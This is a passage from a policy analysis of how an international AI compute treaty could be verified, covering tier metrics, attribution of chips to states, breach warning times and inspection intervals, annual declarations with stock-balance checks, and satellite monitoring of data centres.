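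AI laws have most often used the largest training run as their metric. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent way to verify the figures that developers report. A worse problem for a graded treaty is that, if it bans large training runs, a state that complies will have no large run to declare, even if it owns two million chips. The metric would put that state in the lowest tier, where the checks would be too light to detect a violation of the ban.

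### Three invented states

Suppose Arden has one large, modern cluster of 120,000 H100-equivalents. Belmar has 160,000, in older chips spread over 80 sites. Corvia has only 20,000 at home, but its companies own another 180,000 in two data centres abroad, and its laboratories rent 50,000 more from a foreign cloud company. Arden's chips provide 1,400 H100-equivalents per megawatt, Belmar's 500 and Corvia's 1,000.

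The training-run figures again assume that chips reach 40% of peak speed. Arden has used its whole cluster for 30 days, Belmar a single site for 90 days, and Corvia one of its foreign data centres, with 90,000 H100-equivalents, for 90 days.

| Metric | Arden | Belmar | Corvia | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at home | 120,000 | 160,000 | 20,000 | Belmar, Arden, Corvia |
| TPP at home | 1.9 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.3 billion | Belmar, Arden, Corvia |
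| Largest cluster at home | 120,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | Arden, Corvia, Belmar |
| Power at home | 86 MW | 320 MW | 20 MW | Belmar, Arden, Corvia |
| H100-equivalents installed at home this year | 60,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Arden, Belmar, Corvia |
| Operations in largest training run | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^26 | Corvia, Arden, Belmar |
| H100-equivalents owned anywhere | 120,000 | 160,000 | 200,000 | Corvia, Belmar, Arden |
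| H100-equivalents used anywhere | 120,000 | 160,000 | 250,000 | Corvia, Belmar, Arden |

Each state ranks first on at least one metric and last on at least one other. If the top tier began at 100,000 H100-equivalents, Arden and Belmar would qualify by domestic stock, only Arden by largest cluster, and all three by ownership.

A treaty shouldn't rely on clusters alone, because Belmar has more compute than Arden and its government could move the chips into one building. Belmar also has nearly four times Arden's power but only a third more compute, so a power metric would greatly exaggerate the difference. Corvia has the most compute at its disposal but ranks last on four of the five metrics that count only home territory.

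### Whose compute is it?

Corvia's position depends on attribution, the rule for deciding which state a chip counts toward. A treaty could assign compute to the state where the chips are located, the state whose companies own or operate them, or the state whose people use them.

Location is the simplest basis for assigning compute to states. Only the host state can let inspectors into a building on its territory, and satellites can locate the building. International law generally recognises a state's authority over what happens inside its borders. But under this rule, a state with little AI industry could be placed in a high tier because foreign companies build there. The fifth-largest site by power in Epoch AI's directory is a 473 MW data centre in Johor Bahru, Malaysia.

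A rule based on ownership would cover Corvia. States can claim authority over their own companies abroad, and both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines how often such authority might apply to data centres, using public information on 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56%.

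These estimates are rough because Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in 2024, had limited information about China, and used investment as a stand-in for compute. They found no operator for 53% of the projects, which made up 36% of the investment, so outsiders would often struggle to apply a rule based on nationality. A treaty would also have to choose between the owner's nationality and the operator's, since one company may own the chips that another runs.

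Use is the metric closest to the risk, because the danger comes from what people do with the chips, but it is also the hardest to check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States hosted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, but noted that cloud access lets people elsewhere use many of these machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute developers use from the compute they own. Because developers rarely disclose which chips they have, Epoch often has to estimate their compute from their power capacity and spending. Customers can also change cloud providers much faster than a state can build a data centre, so a count of users might be out of date before inspectors had checked it.

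Regulators can combine the three approaches. Under its 2026 rule, BIS considers where chips are going and where the recipient and its parent company are headquartered. Applicants must also list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. But exporters supply this information to get a licence, and a state that would rather stay in a low tier has no such incentive.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that US policy on foreign sites should consider the host's laws, who owns the site, who controls its operation and the type of work it does. A tier system needs a simpler measure, and could use either the compute a state hosts or the compute its companies own anywhere, whichever is higher. Some chips would count for two states, which is harmless because the totals don't have to add up to the world's supply. Corvia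 would enter the top tier with 200,000 H100-equivalents. The 50,000 chips it rents would count for the states that host and own them, and Corvia could report them in its declaration.

This rule would still need third countries to cooperate. Corvia could order its companies to open their records, but it could not send inspectors into a data centre in another state. Host states would have to accept visits to large foreign-owned sites as a condition of joining the treaty. To be fair to a host such as Malaysia, the treaty could limit the heaviest checks to those sites and treat the rest of the country according to its own stock.

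### A memory criterion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation, has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. The proposal originally defined the clusters that must be registered by speed alone, with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* expanded the definition to also cover any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 GB each.

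The reason for the change was distributed training, in which separate groups of chips work on the same model. The original definition already covered groups networked to work together, but MIRI concluded that this would be hard to enforce against groups each too small to register. A small group's memory limits how much of a model it can hold, so speed is a poor guide to what the group can contribute. For example, ten H200s are only as fast as ten H100s, but they have 1,410 GB of memory, so the new definition covers them, unlike the old one.

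MIRI estimates that counting memory would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model on unregistered hardware. It would also force a violator to split the hardware into five times as many groups, which would mean more people and purchases for others to notice. The estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried, and MIRI had not yet published the full report behind them. But the case for counting memory doesn't depend on the exact figures, because memory can grow without any change in TPP, as it did with the H200.

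Like MIRI, BIS found processing speed alone inadequate, though it was setting export controls. Its January 2026 rule lets exporters to China apply for case-by-case review if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second. A chip that exceeds either limit faces a presumption of denial. MIRI's memory limit applies to capacity instead of bandwidth.

### One metric or two

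Total TPP is the best main metric for assigning states to verification tiers, because it covers a state's whole stock of chips and is defined precisely enough to apply to any chip. A second trigger could move a state up a tier even if its TPP stayed below the threshold. The argument for adding one is that any single metric leaves something out, and states and chip designers will notice what is missing and can increase that instead.

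The argument against extra metrics is that each one gives states more to declare, inspectors more to verify and diplomats more to dispute. A more elaborate index would make this worse. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* combines speed, memory, memory bandwidth, the connections between chips and power into one unit, with weights between 5% and 35%. The initial weights come from industry experience and have not yet been calibrated. In a treaty negotiation, each state would have a reason to argue for weights that made its own chips count for less.

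A second trigger can also make the main one irrelevant. Suppose the top tier began at either 100,000 H100-equivalents of speed or 8 million GB of memory, the amount in 100,000 H100s. A state that bought only H200s would reach the memory threshold at about 57,000 chips. A state that bought only MI325Xs would reach it at about 31,000 chips, or 41,000 H100-equivalents. Both states would enter the top tier at about half the speed threshold, even though the treaty's parties had not agreed to lower it.

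Compute owned abroad is a better second trigger than memory for placing states in tiers. Counting memory instead of speed makes a stock of H200s or MI325Xs look about twice as large, whereas counting foreign holdings made Corvia's stock ten times as large. Memory is more useful for individual clusters, where MIRI applied it. Neither trigger would make much difference to the United States or China, which would probably reach the top tier under any sensible metric. A second trigger would mainly affect states in the middle, so negotiators should check how many real states would change tier before adding one.

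## Deciding what breach must be caught, and how soon

Suppose inspectors visit a site with 10,000 H100s once a year and always notice if the chips are training a forbidden model. If the treaty bans training runs above 10^27 FLOP, the site would need eight years to exceed the limit, so the inspectors would have several chances to stop the run. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, the site could exceed it in 29 days, probably before the inspectors arrived.

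A regime's designers therefore have to define a reference breach and a warning time before they can judge whether any measure is adequate. The reference breach is the smallest violation the regime is designed to catch, and it serves the same purpose as the significant quantity in nuclear inspections. The warning time is the period between the start of a breach and the point when it is too late to usefully stop it. For a training run, that point comes roughly when the run crosses the limit, because a state can copy the resulting model and hide the copies. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* warns that a dangerous AI may be impossible to contain once it exists.

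### The limits in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which name a limit. The strictest is MIRI's, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" for large training runs. Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, proposes caps on both training and inference (running a trained model). The fourth is *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Baker and colleagues are among those who leave the limit open, but they say how much compute their methods are meant to cover.

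The figures in brackets convert speeds into H100s.

| Proposal | Forbidden | Licensed or monitored | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP; further training of existing models above 10^23 | Training above 10^22 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Superintelligence, with a wide safety margin |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above 10^25 FLOP | No separate figure | Models that people could not control |
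| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | The most powerful models, for 20 years |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP; inference above 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | Runaway progress to superintelligence |
| Baker and colleagues | No limit proposed | Thousands of chips used for several months | Secret violations of whatever rules states agree for frontier AI |

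Two rows need some caution. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 as the limit in the pause-button paper, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of the figures cited in regulatory proposals. The numbers for *A Narrow Path* also come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, and the 20-year moratorium comes from *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of the plan.

The compute limits in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand, mainly because they serve different purposes. Scher and colleagues set theirs low enough that between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, and a training run of that size costs about a million dollars. They argue that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, and that a limit set too high could be disastrous. MIRI also expected the agreement to take a year or two to enter into force, by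 which time the same compute would produce a more capable model.

Aguirre can set a much higher cap because he relies on liability law and licensing to control the models below it, and the cap is a last barrier against superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent systems powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low.

Baker and colleagues chose "thousands of chips" largely for practical reasons. A much higher figure might miss future models near the frontier. A much lower one would intrude on consumer hardware, and small violations might be hard to tell from statistical noise because many verification methods rely on sampling and approximation. In FLOP, the range is close to the pause-button figure. For example, 5,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of peak speed would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

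### How long a breach takes

The time a site needs to reach a limit follows from a short formula:

time to breach = FLOP limit ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

At 40% of peak speed, as before, 10,000 H100s perform 10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 operations a second, or about 4 × 10^18. They would reach 10^25 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
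|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 292 days | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 292 days |

A determined violator could train faster. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and 50% utilisation. Together these changes make training 2.5 times as fast, cutting the time from 29 days to 12. A cautious inspectorate would plan for the faster case, just as the IAEA assumes that a state has already built every facility it needs.

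### How often to check

In the worst case, a state starts a forbidden run the day after inspectors leave. The inspectors discover it at the next check, and governments then need time to confirm the finding and get the run stopped. The interval between checks plus this response time must therefore be shorter than the time to breach. The table below gives the largest site, in H100-equivalents, that meets this condition at each interval. It assumes a response time of 30 days, 40% utilisation, and checks that always reveal a run in progress.

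| Checks | Limit of 10^24 FLOP | Limit of 10^25 FLOP | Limit of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 74 | 740 | 7,400 |
| Every three months | 240 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| Every month | 490 | 4,900 | 49,000 |
| Continuous, with an immediate alarm | 970 | 9,700 | 97,000 |

The small state from the first section, with 500 chips at one site, would need 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so an annual check is enough. If the limit were 10^24, the state would need 58 days, and inspectors would have to come every four weeks. An annual check also fails for a site with 10,000 chips under a limit of 10^26. A run of that size would take 292 days, so it could begin and end between two visits. Inspectors would have to return within 262 days to leave time for a response.

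For holdings larger than those in the last row, even continuous monitoring doesn't give enough warning, because a forbidden run would finish within the 30 days that governments need to react. The large state, with two million chips, could in principle reach 10^25 FLOP in three and a half hours. For holdings like these, the treaty has to stop forbidden runs from starting. Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, any run above 10^22 FLOP would need advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. States would update their chip register only every 90 days, which is useful for tracking where the chips are but far too slow to catch a run.

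A check that comes too late to stop a breach can still deter one if inspectors can reconstruct what the chips were doing, because a state that expects to be found out may decide against cheating. But late detection won't deter a state that thinks the value of the finished model outweighs the penalty.

These intervals also assume that each site works alone. Suppose a state has 50 sites with 700 chips each. Under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, an annual check would be enough for each site. But if the state connected them for a single run, the combined 35,000 chips could reach the limit in eight days. This is another reason to base a state's tier on its total compute, and to relax the checks on small sites only if inspectors can tell whether they are working together.

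For hidden sites, the formula gives the number of chips inspectors have to look for, which falls the longer a state is willing to wait. To reach 10^25 FLOP in a month, it would need to hide about 9,700 H100s. Over a year it would need 800, far fewer than the roughly 10,000 at which Koopmanschap and Barten think outside observers can still find most sites. So a regime also has to decide the longest secret run it will try to catch. MIRI notes that a run of two years would be unprecedented and might be detected before it finished.

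### Where the 16-chip line comes from

Scher and colleagues used this kind of calculation to decide which clusters could stay unmonitored. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the agreement requires approval. They would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which it bans training, or five years with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore easily train a model that should have been reported, but training a banned one would be impractical.

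They also chose 16 H100s because very few individuals would own that many, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and because a lower line would be harder to enforce. MIRI admits even clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably, yet Scher and colleagues say the line might have to fall to eight. The notes to the version on If Anyone Builds It suggest a treaty could instead work down in stages, covering sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would deal first with the sites that could break the limit soonest, but owners of smaller clusters would have longer to hide them.

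The line gives much weaker protection against the further training of existing models, which the agreement bans above 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, anyone with a legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could download an openly released model and train it past that limit in about 73 days. Raising the limit would allow larger changes to powerful models, while lowering the line to eight chips would only double the time needed.

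### Is training compute still a good proxy?

All these calculations assume that a given number of operations will keep producing about the same level of capability. Critics of compute thresholds doubt this for two reasons.

The first is that algorithms improve, as the previous section noted. If the compute a model needs keeps falling threefold a year, a training run that now takes 292 days at a site with 10,000 H100s will take 32 days in two years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold on its own. Another invention of that size could make a treaty's limit obsolete with little warning. A commenter on MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP might be enough to build a superintelligence. One H100 can do that much computation in about a day, so no inspectorate could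 enforce a limit that low.

The second is that developers now get much of a model's capability after the initial training, by training the model further on particular skills or letting it use more computation on each answer. MIRI accepts that researchers understand the effects of this later compute less well than those of initial training. A state could keep every training run below the limit and still get better results by running its models for longer.

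*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports that 166 experts surveyed in 2024 disagreed about what role training compute thresholds should play.

Defenders of the thresholds reply that the alternatives are worse. Developers can estimate a run's compute before it begins, but can measure a model's capabilities only after training it. MIRI's *Training Compute Thresholds*, adapting a list from Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), adds that outsiders can verify compute by monitoring chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls such thresholds imperfect but one of the best available ways to decide which models need further scrutiny. This is a more modest use than deciding which models are too dangerous to exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which crossing the threshold would lead to audits of the model and its developer.

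A treaty can also count compute beyond the initial training. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* count the compute spent on fine-tuning and preparing data. If a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, the larger model's training counts too. Aguirre's separate cap on inference speed limits what a developer can gain by using more compute to run a model.

Defenders would lower the limit over time as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. They would test for broad capabilities, because a search for specific dangers could miss unknown ones, and would keep a large safety margin until such tests improve. Under Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days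 unless the United States and China both approved it, so either country could block a lasting reduction.

Lowering the limit works well at declared sites, at least technically. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors who already monitor every chip there can enforce a lower limit with the same methods, though at greater cost. It works much less well for hidden sites, because each time the limit falls, a smaller site can break it. If the 16-chip threshold fell threefold a year, it would drop below a single H100 within three years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better algorithms, which they acknowledge is controversial and would normally be a bad idea.

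A falling limit would also mean more frequent checks for states that had bought no new chips. If a limit of 10^25 FLOP fell threefold a year for two years, an annual check would be enough only for sites of up to 82 H100s, down from 740. The small state would have the same 500 chips in its university, but inspectors would need to check them every five weeks.

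## Collecting and checking annual declarations

Annual declarations are the cheapest level of verification, because analysts can compare them with other records without leaving their office. A state with 500 chips might rarely face any other check. If a state has two million, inspectors also take its declaration with them into the data centres.

### What a state would declare

No treaty has a standard form for declaring compute. The table shows a rough example for Arden, the invented state with 120,000 H100-equivalents in a single cluster.

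| Entry | Arden's return | Records to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | The address and layout of one data centre | Building permits, satellite images |
| Owners | The company that owns the chips and the one that runs them | Company registers and accounts |
| Chips | The number of each model, with serial numbers | Sales and import records |
| Power | 86 MW of capacity | Electricity contracts and bills |
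| Network links | Bandwidth between chips and to other sites | Purchases of network equipment |
| Planned construction | A second hall, due next year | Permits and chip orders |
| Large workloads | The dates and chip-hours of each run above a set size | Billing records |

Serial numbers make the form longer but much harder to falsify. If states declared only a total, the office could not tell whether two states had declared the same chips, or whether a chip that Arden scrapped last year had turned up somewhere else.

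Some data centres already file similar reports. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that the US export-control agency, BIS, requires data centres with "validated end user" status to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs.

The entry on planned construction has a precedent in the chemical treaty, under which states declare some planned activities 60 or 90 days before the year begins. Declarations of past activity are due 90 days after the year ends. On that timetable, a chip that Arden installed in January would first appear in a declaration almost 15 months later. That is a long delay in an industry where the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

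### Owning chips and using them

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, but only five include reports on how the chips are used.

Who uses AI chips, and for what, can't be inferred from who owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* therefore counts those chips as belonging to the cloud companies. Google's chips serve its own AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers, so a declaration of ownership would show how many chips it had but not what share was training new models.

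Declaring what chips are used for is more sensitive than declaring how many a company owns. Analysts can already estimate how many chips a large company has, so declaring the number gives away little. But a list of workloads could reveal when a company's next model is due, how much compute went into it, and which customers or military agencies were running large jobs.

According to Ansari, cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, network layout and power draw, partly to bill customers. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. But a customer could split a large run among several providers, each of which would see only its own part. A government that collected every provider's records could reconstruct the whole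 run. It would still need separate reports from companies that operate their own chips.

### Checks from a desk

The most useful records are those the declaring state doesn't control, such as a foreign chip maker's. An office could follow chip production from the start. The notes to the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It suggest monitoring high-bandwidth memory, logic chips, packaging, testing and server assembly. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a way to convert chip volumes into the amounts of memory, packaging and silicon wafers they use. If a company reported a million chips but had bought enough memory for 1.2 million, the office would ask about the other 200,000.

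Trade records offer another comparison, because one country's exports should match another's imports. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

Records can also disagree when everyone reports honestly. The Federal Reserve (2026) looked at three customs codes that cover AI hardware. The United States and Taiwan reported about $13 billion of trade under these codes in July 2025, but the United States filed most of it under one code, while Taiwan reported more under the other two. An office that compared the records one code at a time would therefore find discrepancies.

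Company accounts can correct a poor estimate. Epoch AI started from analysts' estimates that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed constant, the proportion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025. That seemed unlikely when Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch raised the estimate to about 13%. The method works less well for Amazon, whose capital spending includes warehouses, and for Google, which also buys large numbers of its own custom chips.

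An office could also trace individual chips through their paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald describe taking a random sample of chips and matching their licences, invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents or hide behind obscure ownership structures, and because many chips pass through small resellers. On its own, they think, the method would work only against actors of low to moderate sophistication, a level well below that of a government that controls its own customs service.

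### The stock balance

The office's main test is a simple sum:

expected stock = last year's stock + acquisitions − retirements − exports

If the expected stock is larger than the declared stock, the difference needs an explanation. For example, Arden might have installed 60,000 H100-equivalents this year, while foreign sellers' records show they delivered 75,000.

| Item | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
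| Stock declared last year | 69,000 |
| Plus deliveries in sellers' records | 75,000 |
| Minus retirements that Arden reports | 6,000 |
| Minus exports that other states confirm | 3,000 |
| Expected stock | 135,000 |
| Stock declared this year | 120,000 |
| Difference | 15,000 |
| Minus chips that Arden says are awaiting installation | 10,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 5,000 |

The remaining 5,000 H100s are only 4% of Arden's declared stock, but they could perform 10^25 operations in 58 days. The discrepancy doesn't prove that Arden cheated. For instance, some of the chips could still be in another country, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers.

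The sum works only if the delivery figure is accurate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from public information, and most of its 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it. If the figure for Arden's deliveries were that uncertain, the true number could be from 50,000 to 112,500. The remainder would then lie between minus 20,000 and plus 42,500, so estimation error alone could explain a gap of 5,000. A treaty would therefore have to require manufacturers to hand over their sales records, with serial numbers.

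Electricity bills wouldn't settle the matter either. At Arden's level of efficiency, 5,000 H100-equivalents need about 3.6 MW, or 4% of the site's capacity. Ordinary variation in how heavily the chips are used would hide a difference of that size.

Arden could also hide chips while keeping its totals consistent, for example by reporting 5,000 working chips as scrapped and moving them to an unreported building. The office could ask for serial numbers and recyclers' receipts, but it could be sure the chips were destroyed only if somebody watched it happen.

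The first declaration has a different weakness, because there is no previous year to compare it with. If Arden left 20,000 chips out of its first declaration, it could leave them out of every later one and the balance would still work. But AI compute is growing so fast that an office could work out most of a state's opening stock from a few years of sales records. Epoch AI points out that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's AI compute even if chips never wore out.

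The same kind of sum can test a declaration of use, but it has to be far more exact. If Arden's 120,000 H100-equivalents ran all year, they would provide about 1.05 billion chip-hours. If 1% of those hours were unexplained, they would be enough for 1.5 × 10^25 operations at 40% of peak speed, which is above the limit in the "pause button" proposal. Ordinary downtime could easily exceed 1%, so the sum would not rule out a forbidden run.

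The remainder can be large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000, or more than a third, unaccounted for. Nobody has proved that these chips went to China, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, adds that Megaspeed's complicated ownership may have ties to China. Finding the gap required a count at the sites as well as import records.

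### How far open accounting reaches

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to an owning company. Epoch had matched only about 15% to the facilities that held them. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google's holding as 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total.

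"Traced" also suggests more precision than the method has. Epoch estimated how many chips Nvidia had sold, then divided the total among the largest buyers using Nvidia's statements, analysts' estimates and the buyers' spending. It did not follow individual chips to their owners. The division among buyers is less certain than the sales total, which Epoch could check against Nvidia's announcement that it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025.

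Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, Epoch assigned 1.1 million to China as a whole and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this, leaving around a million untraced. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An office could therefore check most of the world's stock by studying these five American companies, though the hidden chips it most needs to find are probably elsewhere.

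These totals describe the end of 2025 and are already outdated. Shipments of Google's custom chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of the earlier world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds estimates of the compute that five leading developers use. Epoch's database of chip imports, launched in October, uses customs records to estimate where chips end up. By its estimates, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

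The estimate of China's share depends heavily on the method. In Epoch's ownership data, Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but the data left out smuggled chips. Epoch's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate would raise China's share to roughly 8%. The remaining gap may come from the different dates, or from the difference between owning and hosting chips.

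### Late and missing returns

Even if governments report honestly, a declaration system depends on them submitting their declarations. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 101 states that eventually filed chemical declarations for 2024, including 11 with nothing to declare. Twenty-five of the 101 missed the deadline of 31 March 2025, eight of them by no more than a week. Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, one day before the 2025 declaration was due. For 2025, 72 states filed on time, four fewer than for 2024.

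The largest chemical producers, including China, Germany, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, all met the deadline for 2024. The late states included Ecuador, Myanmar and Turkmenistan, as well as a few richer ones such as Belgium and Singapore. This is awkward for a compute ladder, which relies mainly on declarations in states with small holdings.

A state that appears on neither of the OPCW's lists may have nothing to declare, or it may have ignored the requirement. A compute treaty could avoid this ambiguity by requiring every member to file a declaration, even if it has nothing to declare, and by treating a missing declaration as a reason for a visit.

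### The American precedent

The United States briefly had a domestic version of this level of verification under Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order that required reports on large clusters. According to Ansari, the order also required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold and cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers.

Ansari concludes that the order showed that such reporting was administratively workable, but not that it would be accurate if someone tried to evade it. The claim about workability also needs some caution, because a new president revoked the order after about 15 months. A treaty should therefore require members to put their reporting rules into legislation, since a government might otherwise lose the legal power to collect the figures it had promised to declare.

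### Making an omission a breach

Declarations are useful even when the state filing them might lie. Suppose inspectors find 5,000 H100s in an unreported warehouse in Arden. If Arden was required to declare its chips, omitting these is a breach whatever they were used for. Without that requirement, its accusers would have to show that the chips had trained a forbidden model, and the chips may hold no record of their use. Declarations also give inspectors a baseline, so a state that lies has to keep its reported serial numbers, sales and retirements consistent for years.

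The form alone, though, would catch few determined cheats. Epoch AI assumes in its smuggling estimate that about a quarter of diverted compute is detected, with a range of 10–80%. It based that figure partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The known cases were found by prosecutors and journalists, who had informants and court powers as well as paperwork, so an office with only declarations and trade records would probably detect less.

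The stock balance would work worst against a state that makes its own chips, because it depends on sellers the state doesn't control. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. If Huawei and the Chinese government reported the same false number, no foreign sales record would contradict it.

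## Watching from outside with satellites and power data

The office in the previous section could compare Arden's declaration with sales records, but it couldn't look for a building that Arden had left out. Satellites can help with that, and they are an example of what Wasil and colleagues call national technical means, which need no consent from the state being watched. They work because a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and at a large site much of the equipment that supplies the power and removes the heat stands outdoors.

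Intelligence agencies don't publish how well they can monitor data centres from outside. The research company SemiAnalysis also tracks data centres with satellite images, but it sells its model to other companies. Epoch AI publishes its method, so its work is the best guide to what outsiders can learn.

### Recognising a data centre

Epoch AI usually starts with a lead from a company announcement, a news story or a third-party database, then searches satellite images for the data centre. The lead may name only a city or county. After press reports that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings on it. They confirmed the discovery by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

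Cleared land shows up even in free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, whose pixels each cover ten metres of ground. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* used these images to detect the start of construction at 19 sites, 14 of which had lost a substantial amount of vegetation. Janosov already knew where the sites were, though, and the method would work less well in a desert.

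After clearing the land, builders lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add a roof and walls, and install cooling equipment and substations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Part of that time is planning, which satellites can't observe, but an inspectorate that bought new images every three months would still have several chances to notice a large site before any chips were running.

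Images can also test what a state declares about planned construction. On 21 April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it had also moved its completion date from 2025 to December 2026.

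Once the building is up, analysts look for the equipment around it. A large building with lorries and loading bays along its edges, but no cooling units, is probably a warehouse. Most of the features below are recognisable in images with pixels of 50 cm or less.

| Feature | Appearance from above | What it indicates | What can mislead analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | Grey slab with metal frames, boxes and cables | Roughly how much grid power the site can take | Often indoors in China and in hot, dry countries |
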